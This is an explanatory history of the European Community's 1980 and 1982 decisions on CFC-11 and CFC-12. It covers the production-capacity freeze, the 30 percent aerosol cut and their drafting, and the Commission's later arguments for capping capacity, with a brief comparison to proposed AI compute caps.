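# The European Community's 1980 limits on CFC aerosols and production capacity

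## CFCs, spray cans and European industry in the 1970s

In 1980 the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, set two limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that scientists suspected of destroying the ozone layer. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 26 March 1980 concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1980) required the nine member states to stop their industries from adding capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most widely used CFCs. The member states also had to cut the use of both in spray cans by at least 30 percent from 1976 levels by the end of 1981.

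The limit on capacity is the odder of the two. A chemical works pollutes through what it makes, so limiting its capacity helps the atmosphere only if it would otherwise have expanded. The effect of the European limit therefore depended heavily on how much idle plant the industry already had. People who propose a compute cap, a legal limit on the computing power used to train or run AI systems or on the chips that supply it, face a similar choice between limiting equipment and limiting its use.

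### The two gases and their uses

CFC-11 (CCl₃F) consists of one carbon atom joined to three chlorine atoms and one fluorine atom. CFC-12 (CCl₂F₂) has two chlorine and two fluorine atoms instead. Rowland (1995) explains the numbering in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*. The last digit is the number of fluorine atoms, the digit before it is the number of hydrogen atoms plus one, and the hundreds digit, which chemists drop when it is zero, is the number of carbon atoms minus one. Chlorine atoms fill the remaining bonds. European legal texts use the names F-11 and F-12 for these two substances.

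CFC-11 and CFC-12 are stable, non-toxic and non-flammable, and they do not corrode metal, so for decades they seemed to be ideal industrial chemicals. Manufacturers first used them in refrigerators. Spray cans followed during the Second World War, when researchers at the US Department of Agriculture found that insecticide worked much better as a fine mist, as Nangle (1989) recounts in *Stratospheric Ozone*. Hairsprays and deodorants came later, and in the 1960s foam manufacturers began using CFC-11 and car makers CFC-12 for air conditioning.

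World CFC output grew from 500 tonnes in 1931 to about 149,000 in 1960 and peaked at 851,000 in 1974, according to *Social and Economic Implications of Controlling the Use of Chlorofluorocarbons* (Kendall, Bevington and Crayston, 1978), a consultants' study for the European Commission.

Nearly all the CFCs produced end up in the air, some sooner than others. In a spray can, the CFC is the propellant, a liquefied gas that drives out the contents and escapes with them. Soft foam for furniture and bedding also loses its CFC quickly. Refrigerators leak theirs or release it when they are scrapped, and rigid insulating foam holds most of its gas for years. Kendall and colleagues report that 8.6 million of the 9.9 million tonnes made worldwide by the end of 1977 had already escaped. A year's output is therefore a fair guide to emissions, with a lag for some of the non-aerosol uses (refrigeration,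 foam plastics, solvents and others).

### The 1974 theory

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFC-11 in the air near his home in western Ireland and then in every sample from a voyage to Antarctica. The total amount in the atmosphere roughly equaled all the CFC-11 industry had ever made. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, and Mario Molina, who joined his group in 1973, set out to learn what eventually happened to the gas.

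They began with the ways in which the lower atmosphere normally cleans itself. Sunlight breaks up coloured gases such as chlorine. Rain washes out soluble ones, and compounds with carbon-hydrogen bonds oxidise. None of this works on CFC-11 or CFC-12, so the molecules drift about for decades until some of them reach a height of 25 to 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone. There they meet ultraviolet light of very short wavelength, which splits off a chlorine atom. The chlorine reacts with ozone (O₃) in two steps:

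Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction removes an ozone molecule. The second uses up a free oxygen atom that might otherwise have formed new ozone, and releases the chlorine atom to react again. Rowland estimates that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had already worked out this cycle while considering volcanoes and rocket exhaust. Rowland and Molina identified a far bigger source of chlorine in CFCs, which industry was releasing at a rate of close to a million tonnes a year.

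Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light. The shortest and most harmful wavelengths never reach the ground, but some of the band called UV-B does. A thinner ozone layer lets in more UV-B, which causes sunburn and skin cancer and, as Nangle describes, can also damage crops and marine life.

Early measurements supported some of the theory. In 1975 two research groups used balloons to sample the stratosphere and found that CFC-11 decreased with height much as Rowland and Molina had calculated. By 1995 the best estimates of how long the gases last were 50 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12, both within the ranges the two chemists had given twenty years before. On those figures, about 60 percent of the CFC-11 released in 1976 was still in the air in 2000, and nearly 80 percent of the CFC-12. Stopping emissions would therefore do little for the ozone layer in the short run, and waiting would commit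 later generations to whatever damage followed.

Nobody in the 1970s had measured a loss of ozone. Kendall and colleagues found no consensus in 1978 on whether CFCs had yet reduced the ozone layer, and forecasts of the eventual loss kept changing. Even so, by the end of the decade the United States, Sweden, Norway and Canada had banned, or were in the process of banning, most CFC aerosols.

### The European market

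The Community was more cautious and had more at stake in spray cans. According to the European Commission's *Chlorofluorocarbons on the Environment* (1980), Community producers made 326,433 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1976, or 40.8 percent of the world total. (The figure includes some imports by the producers, which the Commission believed to be very small.) They sold about 244,000 tonnes inside the Community and exported about 84,000. Some 177,000 tonnes of the Community sales went into spray cans, more than half of what the producers made that year.

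The Commission's sales figures for 1978 show the contrast with other markets. The right-hand column covers sales outside the Community by companies that reported to the American chemical manufacturers' association.

| Use of CFC-11 and CFC-12, 1978 | Share of sales in the Community | Share of sales elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | 65.0% | 37.3% |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 8.8% | 39.1% |
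| Foam plastics | 23.6% | 18.4% |
| Other uses | 2.6% | 5.2% |

Part of this gap existed before the ozone theory had much effect on what people bought. In 1974, spray cans accounted for 75 percent of CFC consumption in the Community and 62 percent in the United States, where cars and buildings used far more air conditioning. The gap widened when American consumers turned away from aerosols.

European companies filled 1,867 million spray cans in 1977, a third of the world's production. More than half held personal products such as hairspray, deodorant and cologne, which relied most on CFCs. In Britain in 1976, CFCs propelled 97 percent of hairsprays but only 6 percent of household products. The main substitutes, propane and butane, were already common in household sprays. They were cheaper than CFCs but flammable, so a company that wanted to switch had to pay for extensive safety precautions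 and, in some towns, might have had to move its plant. Kendall and colleagues estimated that the aerosol industry employed about 43,000 people, compared with about 2,300 who made CFCs and the chemicals that go into them.

Only five of the nine member states made CFCs. A survey of governments for 1974 lists 88,300 tonnes for West Germany, 72,000 each for France and the United Kingdom, 38,000 for Italy and 29,000 for the Netherlands. The producers advised the consultants not to rely on these numbers, so they are best taken as a rough ranking. The other four states, Belgium, Denmark, Ireland and Luxembourg, bought CFCs from their neighbours or from more distant countries.

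Ten companies, all part of large chemical or industrial groups, ran the plants. They included ICI in Britain, Hoechst in West Germany, Montedison in Italy and the Dutch subsidiary of the American firm Du Pont. No country had more than two sellers. Where there were two, either could have subtracted its own sales from a national total to find the other's. To prevent this, the companies sent their figures to a firm of accountants, which passed on only the total for the whole Community. As a result, there are good figures for the Community but few for individual countries.

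### Capacity and output

A factory that can make at most 100 units a year with its existing equipment, but makes only 60, has a production capacity of 100 units a year and an output of 60.

Now suppose the government forbids the factory to raise its capacity above 100 units a year. Under this capacity cap, output can still rise by two thirds, from 60 to 100. If the government instead sets an output cap of 75 units a year, output can rise by only 15 units, or 25 percent. That percentage is the cap's headroom, which is the gap between a cap and the present level of whatever is capped, as a percentage of that level.

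A cap binds when it makes someone do less than they otherwise would. The output cap of 75 units does not bind while customers want 60, but it does once they want 80. The capacity cap binds only if the owner would otherwise have built more plant. It leaves no room for expansion, because capacity is already at 100, but an owner with 40 units of capacity standing idle has little reason to expand.

European CFC makers had spare capacity in the late 1970s. Kendall and colleagues estimated that the Community's plants could make about 422,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11, CFC-12 and the less common CFC-113 and CFC-114, and that output in 1977 was below 80 percent of this. The European Commission also wrote in 1980 that capacity had exceeded demand "for some years".

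The estimate of 422,000 tonnes is rough because a plant's capacity depends on which CFCs it makes. Manufacturers make CFC-11 and CFC-12 together by reacting carbon tetrachloride with hydrogen fluoride over a catalyst. They can vary the proportions of the two within fairly wide limits, and the amount a plant can make in a year varies with those proportions. Some plants also switch between different CFCs in batches, so their capacity for any one depends on how much of the others they are making. Kendall and colleagues warned that a CFC plant has no fixed capacity. A government that wants to cap capacity must first decide how to measure it, a problem that hardly arises when capping tonnes produced.

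### How the Community made law

The European Commission, the Community's executive body, proposed legislation. The European Parliament and the Economic and Social Committee, which represented employers, trade unions and other interests, gave non-binding opinions. The Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, made the decision. The environment ministers agreed on the CFC measure on 17 December 1979, according to a minister's written answer to the British Parliament four days later (Hansard, 1979). The Council formally adopted the measure in March 1980.

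The Community's founding treaty gave it no specific powers over the environment. The Council therefore relied on Article 235, which allowed the Community to act when this was necessary to reach one of its objectives and the treaty had not provided the means. The Council had to consult the Parliament, as the Commission noted in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1979)242* (1979), and act unanimously. Any of the nine governments, including the five with CFC plants on their territory, could therefore block a measure.

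This favoured measures that the most reluctant government could accept. In 1978, Kendall and colleagues doubted that a proposal for very early regulation would win "immediate and unanimous support", and they expected at least three years to pass between a first proposal and its application by the member states. But there was also some pressure to make any regulation Community-wide. Industry argued to the consultants that if single countries regulated alone, firms in the others would gain a trade advantage.

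The 1980 measure was a decision, which in Community law binds those to whom it is addressed. It was addressed to the member states and placed no direct duty on ICI or Hoechst. Each government had to take "all appropriate measures" to bring its own industry into line, and could choose which measures to use.

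## What the Council decided in 1980 and 1982

The European Commission proposed the capacity freeze in August 1977, more than two and a half years before it became law. In *Fluorocarbons in the environment* (1977), it drafted a recommendation that member states take "all appropriate measures" to prevent any further increase in the Community's capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12. They were also to coordinate their research, encourage the aerosol and foam industries to look for alternatives to the two gases, and encourage manufacturers and users of equipment to stop leaks.

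The governments had probably accepted these terms already. Their experts met in January 1977, a Council working party met in February and April, and the Commission based its draft on the common position that came out of these talks. The Community presented that position at a conference of the main producing and consuming countries in Washington at the end of April. Most delegations there wanted more research and thought the second half of 1978 would be a good time to revisit the question.

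Two weeks after the Washington conference, American regulators proposed to ban most CFC aerosols in three steps between October 1978 and April 1979. The Commission described the American plan but proposed no cut in aerosols. It paid a good deal of attention to jobs, counting 50,000 in Britain that depended in some way on making or using fluorocarbons and 20,000 in France that depended on aerosols. According to a Dutch study it cited, banning the existing propellants in about 18 months would eliminate 725 to 950 jobs in the Netherlands, compared with 200 to 400 if the ban took about four years and satisfactory substitutes were available.

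The European Parliament's environment committee thought the draft too weak. Its rapporteur, Jahn (1977), pointed out in *Report drawn up on behalf of the Committee on the Environment* that recommendations bound nobody and that member states rarely followed them. The committee voted unanimously to ask for a binding law, with a ban on CFC propellants as well as the freeze on capacity. It argued partly on commercial grounds that if only the United States banned CFC aerosols, American companies would get ahead in substitutes and take more of the world market.

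The ministers adopted the Commission's four requests, with small changes, in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Resolution of 30 May 1978 on fluorocarbons in the environment* (1978). A resolution is a political statement and has no more legal force than a recommendation. So from May 1978 until March 1980, the Community had a voluntary freeze on production capacity, without a numerical limit, and no limit on how much CFC anyone made or used.

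The ministers also promised to re-examine the subject in the second half of 1978. In June of that year, a British minister told Parliament that the government had no proposals to ban or restrict CFC aerosols and would decide after its own review late in the year (Hansard, 1978).

### Where the 30 percent came from

West Germany invited governments to a conference on CFCs in Munich from 6 to 8 December 1978. Thirteen other countries came, among them the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway. On the opening day the Community's members agreed on a common position, which the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1979) reproduces. They now thought it desirable to reduce CFC use "as a precautionary measure", and wanted to do so through a Community policy aimed particularly at aerosols.

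The conference unanimously called for a significant reduction in CFC releases from 1975 levels "in the next few years", but set no percentage. Its policy recommendation did not mention production capacity either, so the capacity freeze remained a Community idea.

The percentage came from the West German government. At a meeting of environment ministers on 18 and 19 December, its delegation asked the Council to have the Commission look into a common approach on these lines:

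- Member states could cut the use of fluorocarbons in aerosols by 30 percent from the 1975 level before 1 January 1981.
- In the first half of 1981, the Community would check whether they had done so and consider new measures in the light of the latest science.
- If new data suggested that the danger had increased, the Community would reduce use further.

The Council told the Commission to make concrete proposals as soon as it could. People soon attributed the German figure to the Munich conference. In July 1979 a British member of Parliament asked whether the government would achieve the 30 percent reduction "recommended by the Munich conference". According to Hansard (1979), the minister expected a significant reduction in releases, "perhaps as much as 30 per cent", but did not commit the government to a date.

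### From proposal to Decision

The Commission sent its proposal to the Council on 14 May 1979. The ministers agreed on a final version on 17 December, and the Council adopted it on 26 March 1980 as Council Decision 80/372/EEC (the 1980 Decision). It took effect on 3 April, when the Council notified the member states.

| | West German request, December 1978 | Commission proposal, May 1979 | 1980 Decision |
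|---|---|---|---|
| Production capacity | Not included | No increase for CFCs in general | No increase for CFC-11 and CFC-12 |
| Cut in aerosol use | 30% | 30% | At least 30% |
| Baseline year | 1975 | 1976 | 1976 |
| Deadline for the cut | Before 1 January 1981 | 31 December 1981 | 31 December 1981 |
| Substances in the aerosol cut | Fluorocarbons in general | CFCs in general | CFC-11 and CFC-12 |
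| Checking the cut | Community examination in the first half of 1981 | Each state to supply data by 30 June 1982 | No provision |
| Review of the policy | First half of 1981 | First half of 1982 | First half of 1980 |
| Deadline for further measures | None | 31 December 1982 | 30 June 1981 |

The Commission thus gave industry a year longer than West Germany had asked for. It did not explain why it moved the baseline from 1975 to 1976, but the reason was probably practical. According to the European Commission's *Chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1982), producers had supplied annual totals for the whole Community since 1976. There was no comparable figure for 1975 to measure a cut against.

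The Council then narrowed the range of substances covered. The Commission's draft referred to "chlorofluorocarbons" without naming any, which would have included CFC-113 and CFC-114. The final text covers only CFC-11 and CFC-12, so companies could still build unlimited capacity for the others. In 1981 the Community produced a little under 45,000 tonnes of CFC-113 and CFC-114, compared with about 300,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12.

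In other respects the ministers tightened the draft. They changed "30 percent" to "at least 30 percent". The draft had referred loosely to the use of CFCs in aerosols, but the Decision applies to the use of the two gases by a country's industry "in the filling of aerosol cans". The British total therefore included cans filled in Britain for export to Africa but not cans imported from Switzerland.

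The Council of the European Communities' most consequential deletion was Article 4 of the draft, which would have required each government to send the Commission data on CFC use in aerosols by 30 June 1982, so that the Commission could check the cut "in relation to each Member State". The Council kept a duty to share the results of any studies or research, "subject to considerations of commercial confidentiality". It also removed an article that would have made governments consult the Commission while planning their cuts, to avoid disrupting trade within the common market.

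But each member state had to make the 30 percent cut on its own, as the European Commission (1980) confirmed when it reviewed the policy in June 1980. In that report, the Commission had national sales figures for only one of the nine members, West Germany. It could follow the Community total from year to year, but a larger cut in one country could mask a shortfall in another.

Confidentiality probably explains some of this, because the CFC producers gave the Commission only Community totals to keep individual companies' sales secret. But the obligation concerned the companies that put the gas into cans. There were many more of these than producers, and governments could have asked them instead. Denmark, which had no CFC producers, later gave the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) a breakdown of its CFC use for 1976, 1978 and 1979, with aerosols listed separately.

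The review was also oddly timed. The Council undertook to re-examine the measures "in the course of the first half of 1980", within barely three months of adopting them. The aerosol deadline was eighteen months after the end of that period, so the Council could consider new science and sales figures in the review but could not establish whether the policy had worked.

The Council also did not specify how governments should carry out either obligation, so a government could try to meet them through promises from a few companies, without passing a law of its own. In a separate statement, the Council asked the Commission to report on ways of reaching agreements with the industries concerned. British officials were already discussing measures with the trade associations in July 1979.

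### Who wanted more, and who wanted less

The Council deliberated in private, so the published documents give only a partial view of the bargaining. West Germany clearly wanted a faster cut in aerosols than the Council adopted. The Netherlands was probably on the same side. In July 1980 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, in *Prohibition of the use of chlorofluorcarbons and on other measures* (1980), named it alongside the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway as a country that was taking or preparing steps to limit CFC aerosols. (The Council of Europe is a separate organisation from the Community, with more members.)

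Britain got almost exactly what it wanted. Tom King, a minister at the Department of the Environment, told Parliament that the terms of 17 December were "in line with the recommendation" that the department had published in October 1979 (Hansard). He said the policy would stay under review because the science was uncertain. Four days after the Council meeting, another minister said there were "no other plans" for the Community to reduce CFC production or use (Hansard). In June 1980, when a member of Parliament asked about limits on non-essential uses such as sprays, the government answered only by pointing to the Decision (Hansard, 1980).

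The positions of France and Italy, the other large producers, are harder to establish. Both had a veto and accepted the final text, but that is weak evidence about what they would have preferred.

### The freeze goes abroad

Other governments soon took notice of the Decision. On 15 April 1980, Barbara Blum, deputy administrator of the US Environmental Protection Agency, described it at an international meeting on CFCs in Oslo. Her *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1980) gives the deadline for the 30 percent cut in aerosols as June 1981, but the correct date is 31 December 1981. Blum may have confused it with 30 June 1981, the date by which the Council was supposed to adopt any further measures.

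In the same speech, Blum announced that the United States would propose holding its own CFC production to the 1979 level, about 250,000 tonnes a year. This proposal would cap output, whereas the Community had just chosen to cap production capacity.

Two weeks later, on 29 April 1980, UNEP's Governing Council, the programme's decision-making body, recommended against any increase in the capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12. It also mentioned the Community's measures with approval and urged "significant reductions" in CFC use, especially in countries that used a lot, but gave no percentage or date. UNEP had no power to enforce the decision, which it later circulated to its ozone committee (UNEP, 1981).

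### Thirty-one months without a definition

Neither the Community nor UNEP had yet settled what production capacity meant. The 1980 Decision prohibited an increase in capacity but gave no starting figure or method of measurement. A company might fit a better pump to an existing line and make 5 percent more CFC-12 a day, or change the proportions of CFC-11 and CFC-12 that the line made. Neither the company nor its government could tell from the Decision whether capacity had risen.

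On 11 June 1981, the ministers took up the problem and asked the European Commission for a proposal that would reaffirm the freeze "on the basis of a precise definition". The Commission produced its *Proposal for a Council Decision on the consolidation of precautionary measures* (1981) on 8 October. The proposal contained the definition and the figure that the Council adopted on 15 November 1982, in Decision 82/795/EEC (the 1982 Decision). By then the freeze had been in force for more than 31 months, and the Council was 16 months past its own deadline for further measures.

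The annex to the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 15 November 1982 on the consolidation of precautionary measures* (1982) sets out a simple calculation:

annual capacity = full capacity in 24 hours of continuous service × average number of days a year the plants can run

The number of days assumes "normal conditions of maintenance and safe operability". For the Community as a whole the Council used a weighted mean of 332 days, which leaves 33 days a year for maintenance and other stoppages. It set the total capacity of all ten producers at 480,000 tonnes a year. The implied daily rate is

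480,000 ÷ 332 ≈ 1,446 tonnes a day.

The mean has to be a weighted one because large plants matter more than small ones. Take a plant that can make 200 tonnes a day for 340 days a year and another that can make 100 tonnes a day for 316 days. Their combined capacity is 68,000 + 31,600 = 99,600 tonnes a year. Dividing by their combined daily rate of 300 tonnes gives 332 days, whereas a plain average of 340 and 316 would give 328. (The annex does not state the weights, but the daily rate above is exact only if they are the plants' daily capacities.)

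The definition gave everyone the same formula, but applying it still required engineering judgements. Each extra day in the mean number of operating days raises the calculated capacity by 1,446 tonnes a year, or 0.3 percent. If engineers had judged that the plants could safely run for 342 days a year instead of 332, the same equipment would have had a capacity of about 494,000 tonnes. The annex also does not specify what mixture of CFC-11 and CFC-12 to assume when measuring a full day's production.

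In defining production capacity, the Council counted all lines producing CFC-11 and CFC-12 on 26 March 1980, "either exclusively or on a seasonal basis". The Commission's draft had "on a campaign basis", which is the clearer term. In a chemical works, a campaign is a period in which a line makes one product before switching to another.

Including these part-time lines could add a lot to the total. Suppose a line can make 100 tonnes of CFC-12 a day and can run for 332 days a year, but its owner makes CFC-12 on only half of those days and some other CFC on the rest. The line produces 16,600 tonnes of CFC-12 a year, but its capacity under the formula is 33,200 tonnes, because the Council multiplied by the days a plant is able to run, not the days it spends on the two gases. The annex does not mention this case, but that is the natural reading of it.

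This may help to explain why the official figure was so high. The Council's 480,000 tonnes was 14 percent more than the 422,000 that Kendall and colleagues had estimated in 1978, even though their estimate also covered CFC-113 and CFC-114. The companies may also have added capacity in the meantime. The Council had asked for a freeze in May 1978, but it counted the lines producing in March 1980, so any expansion between those dates raised the permitted total. Output was about 300,000 tonnes a year when the Council adopted the figure.

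In July 1981 UNEP wrote to all governments asking for data on CFC production capacity, and suggested a definition that would have counted even more equipment than the Community's. It used the same formula, but covered all lines "capable of producing" CFC-11 and CFC-12, according to the text UNEP printed in *A Review of Government Responses to Governing Council Decision 8/7B and 9/13B* (1982). This would include a line that could have made CFC-12 but had never done so, which the Community's definition excluded. The Community's wording is stricter for a freeze because equipment that its owner was using for something else does not count towards the limit.

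### One figure for the whole Community

Another difficulty was that the 1982 Decision gave only a Community total, 480,000 tonnes. The 1980 Decision had required each government to prevent industry on its territory from increasing production capacity, and in 1981 the Commission still described the rule as no increase "in any Member State".

If a Dutch plant had added 5,000 tonnes of capacity while a French company scrapped a production line of the same capacity, the Community's total would have been unchanged, but the Netherlands would seem to have broken the 1980 Decision. The Commission would have needed the Dutch capacity figure for March 1980 to prove it, but the annex gives no national figures.

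Capacity figures were hard to get. Britain gave UNEP the Community total of 480,000 tonnes before the Council had adopted it, in a reply that UNEP summarised in January 1982, but said that Community rules protecting commercial interests prevented any breakdown by country. West Germany supplied no capacity data because of its regulations on the protection of competition. Italy acknowledged the request but sent no data. A government could ask its own producers in confidence, but other governments had no obvious way to check the answer.

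In its 1982 Decision, the Council required member states to "facilitate the periodic collection" of information on the production and use of CFC-11 and CFC-12. This requirement was much weaker than the deleted 1979 article because it set no date and did not require figures for each country. The Commission had again wanted to cover CFCs in general, and the Council again limited the scope to these two gases.

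For non-aerosol uses, where sales were rising, the member states only had to cooperate with the Commission to reduce losses and develop better technology. By June 1982 this cooperation meant codes of good practice for refrigeration and solvents, and research into capturing the gas that escaped from foam factories. The Council set no limit on these industries' use of CFCs.

### The aerosol standstill that disappeared

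In June 1981 the ministers had asked for a definition, and also for the new measure to consolidate the reduction in aerosol use "already achieved" and allow for a greater one. The Commission's draft included only the consolidation. Under the draft, from the end of 1981, no member state's industry could use more CFC-11 and CFC-12 to fill aerosol cans than it had used in 1981, and that level had to be at least 30 percent below the 1976 level.

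The 1982 Decision contains no such article. Aerosols appear only in its preamble, which refers to the cut the Council ordered in 1980. The Council also declared in the preamble that the existing measures "need to be maintained and consolidated", but it consolidated only the freeze on capacity.

The loss was modest in tonnes. A 30 percent cut from the 1976 figure of 176,914 tonnes gives the Community a ceiling of about 123,800 tonnes, and sales to the aerosol industry had already fallen to 116,139 tonnes in 1981. The standstill would have capped sales at that 1981 level, removing room for about 7,700 tonnes of renewed growth, or nearly 7 percent.

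That comparison is valid only if the 30 percent cut still applied after 1981, which is not certain. The 1980 Decision required industry to make the cut "not later than 31 December 1981", but did not explicitly require it to stay at the lower level afterwards, as a standstill would have.

The Council gave no reason for dropping it. Scientific forecasts that had become less alarming while the Council was considering the proposal may have played a part. In June 1982 the Commission reported that UNEP's ozone committee now expected an eventual ozone loss of 5 to 10 percent if releases of CFC-11 and CFC-12 continued at their present rate. The committee had estimated about 10 percent in 1980 and 15 percent in 1979. The Commission saw no reason to change the policy of precaution, and its proposal for a standstill was still before the Council. The ministers instead agreed to carry out another review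 by 30 June 1983 and to adopt any further measures by the end of that year.

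## The European case for capping capacity

In May 1981 UNEP's Governing Council set up a working group to draft a treaty on the ozone layer. By 1984 the group was also working on a protocol, a separate agreement that would set limits on CFCs. The Community's draft protocol appears in UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985). It would have extended both parts of the 1980 Decision, the capacity freeze and the 30 percent aerosol cut, to every country that joined, while requiring nothing new of European industry. Countries would have had two years to make the aerosol cut, and developing countries would have been exempt for uses they considered vital.

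The Toronto Group, whose members included the United States, Canada, Finland, Norway and Sweden, proposed a rival draft. Under it, each country could cut its aerosol use by 80 percent, ban all but essential aerosols, cut its aerosol use by 70 percent and cap its production capacity, or cut its total CFC use by 20 percent.

European experts defended the capacity cap at meetings in Geneva in October 1984 and January 1985. The European Commission set out their case most fully in *Some Observations on the Alternative control Measures Proposed for Article 2*, dated 27 February 1985, less than three weeks before a diplomatic conference in Vienna. The Commission called the Toronto Group's plan "a multi-option to disaster".

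### Growth outside the spray can

The Commission mainly argued that aerosols were a shrinking part of the problem. It used figures that the American chemical manufacturers' association had collected from 20 producers in western Europe, the Americas, Australia and Japan. Between 1976 and 1983, these companies' annual sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12 for aerosols fell from 432,000 tonnes to 212,000, while sales for all other uses rose from 318,000 tonnes to 433,000, or 4.5 percent a year. The Community followed the same pattern. In 1982 the Commission reported that the Community's non-aerosol sales had grown by 40 percent between 1976 and 1981. Foam plastics accounted for most of the increase.

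The Commission then asked what would happen if aerosol sales stayed at their 1983 level and the other uses grew by only 3 percent a year. In tonnes, with *t* as the number of years after 1983:

annual output = 212,000 + 433,000 × 1.03^*t*

In 2027 this comes to 1.8 million tonnes, nearly three times the 1983 total of 645,000. The Commission gave the same figure for a date "before the year 2030". It added that in 50 years it would hardly matter whether governments had cut aerosol use, frozen it or let it return to the 1976 level. Putting different aerosol figures into the same formula is one way to check that claim.

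| Aerosol sales after 1983 | Output in 2033 (million tonnes) | Year in which output passes 1.8 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.90 | 2032 |
| Frozen at 212,000 tonnes | 2.11 | 2027 |
| Back to 432,000 tonnes, then frozen | 2.33 | 2022 |
| Growing by 3% a year | 2.83 | 2018 |

Eliminating CFC aerosols would delay reaching 1.8 million tonnes by only five years, compared with freezing them. The assumed growth rate was well below the average since 1976, and UNEP's executive director had warned the Geneva meeting in January that output of the two gases had risen by about 7 percent in 1983.

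The Commission compared this path with a world capacity cap. The Community's plants were running at about 65 percent of capacity, so European output could grow by a factor of about 1.55 before it reached the limit of 480,000 tonnes. If the same factor applied to the companies in the projection, their output could rise from 645,000 tonnes a year to no more than about 1 million.

But annual output in 2033 is a poor measure of the harm. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the damage depends on total releases over many years, and early cuts count for more than the table suggests. On the Commission's figures, if every country had stopped using CFC aerosols at the start of 1984, which was more than anyone proposed, the ban would have avoided 212,000 tonnes a year. By the end of 2027 that would have come to 9.3 million tonnes, nearly as much as the world had made up to 1977. A cap of 1 million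 tonnes would have had no effect until 2004, when output would otherwise have passed it, and would have avoided 8.8 million tonnes by the end of 2027. The cap's total savings would exceed the ban's only in 2028. The gap would then widen quickly, because the cap would be preventing more than 800,000 tonnes a year and the ban still only 212,000.

The arithmetic about non-aerosol uses is therefore right, and it shows that no policy confined to spray cans could have been enough in the long run. But for the first forty years, aerosol cuts would have done at least as much as the cap, so the arithmetic does not show that they were nearly worthless.

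The Commission also wrote that the existing limit on the Community's own aerosols meant "no increase of CFC use in that area" beyond the 1981 level. This is hard to reconcile with the law, because the Commission had proposed such a standstill in 1981 but the Council left it out of the 1982 Decision.

### Few producers, thousands of users

The second, practical argument was that a government could monitor a few CFC factories much more easily than every user. Thousands of companies filled spray cans, blew foam or serviced refrigerators, but only a small number made CFCs. The Commission believed that the 20 companies in its projection represented about 90 percent of the world industry. At the October meeting, the Community's expert suggested that the Community could license each producer's capacity, according to UNEP's *Report of the Working Group on its Work at the First Part* (1984).

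The Commission reported that the Community had no particular problem applying its cap. This is weak evidence, since companies with a third of their capacity idle had little reason to break a rule against adding more.

The case for a cap was also economic. A ban on aerosols requires officials to decide which use of CFCs is the least valuable, while a limit on total supply leaves that to the market. As demand approaches the limit, the price should rise, and the users who can recycle or replace CFCs most cheaply will do so first. The Commission did not explain the role of prices, but this is presumably what it meant when it called a cap the best way to steer recycling and substitutes in "the most cost effective directions". Industry would also know the limit years ahead and could prepare for it. The Community's expert told the January meeting that if countries later had to curtail some uses,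 they could do so in an orderly way and keep the economic damage small.

How well a capacity cap works depends on how soon companies expect it to restrict production. The Commission thought that European output might reach the cap by 2000, which was so far off that a foam manufacturer in 1985 had little incentive to reduce its use of CFCs.

Trade was a weaker part of the case. The Commission pointed out that under the Toronto Group's plan, a country that chose to cut its total use could still make unlimited quantities of CFCs for export, and countries that had restricted only aerosols could buy these for refrigerators and foam. It also complained that a country choosing the option with a capacity cap could import as much as it liked, but the European draft did not restrict imports either. The Community's expert replied in January that imports and exports were irrelevant because the aim was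 to apply the measures worldwide. That is a fair answer only if every significant producer joins, so that all imports come from capped plants. In October the same expert had said that the Community monitored its imports, had seen no substantial shift towards them, and could use customs controls if necessary.

These are mostly good reasons to regulate the companies that make CFCs, but none of them is a reason to limit capacity instead of output. An output cap would also have covered every use and applied to the same few companies, and it would have been easier to check because output is simpler to measure than capacity. There is at least one argument for stopping construction, because a company that has paid for a new plant will fight any later limit that leaves the plant idle. The Commission did not make this argument, and it did not compare the two kinds of cap in its paper.

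The general argument for controlling supply outlasted the policy it was meant to support. In June 1988, as the Community prepared to limit output, a British minister told Parliament that emissions were "best limited through controlling supply rather than specific uses, such as aerosols" (Hansard, 1988).

### How much growth was safe

The Commission wrote that world capacity "could safely be allowed to rise" by a factor of 1.55. It got the number from the amount of idle plant in Europe and had no comparable figure for the rest of the world, where neither UNEP nor the manufacturers' association had managed to collect complete data. It considered this much growth safe because atmospheric scientists' forecasts had become far less alarming in five years.

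In 1979 UNEP's ozone committee forecast a 15 percent loss of ozone if releases stayed constant. Attempts to find new reactions or large errors that would seriously challenge the forecast had failed, and the committee thought they were becoming less likely to succeed, according to UNEP's *Environmental Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and its Impact* (1980). But within two years the committee had lowered its estimate to 5 to 10 percent. In October 1984 R. T. Watson, who had chaired a technical group on ozone, told the treaty negotiators that the estimate was now only 3 to 5 percent. He gave the estimate from about five years earlier as 18 percent, slightly higher than the committee's.

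This fall came entirely from changes in scientists' understanding of the reactions, because the calculations Watson compared held CFC output at its 1977 level and kept the other gases constant.

The other gases improved the outlook further. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the destruction of ozone there. Methane turns active chlorine into hydrogen chloride, which does not attack ozone, and helps form ozone at lower altitudes. Both gases were increasing, as was nitrous oxide, which contributes to ozone loss. Watson reported that if all these trends continued, CFC emissions would have to grow by 3 percent a year to reduce total ozone by 3.5 percent by 2050.

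The Community's expert built the case for the cap on this figure. He said that output would have to rise sevenfold to cause such a loss, and that the cap would never let European output rise by more than a factor of 1.5. The sevenfold rise is simply 3 percent growth compounded from 1984 to 2050:

1.03^66 ≈ 7

It is therefore the output at the end of one particular path. Nobody had shown that output could rise to six times its current level and stay there safely. Even so, a ceiling of 1.5 was far below seven, which left some room for the forecasts to be wrong.

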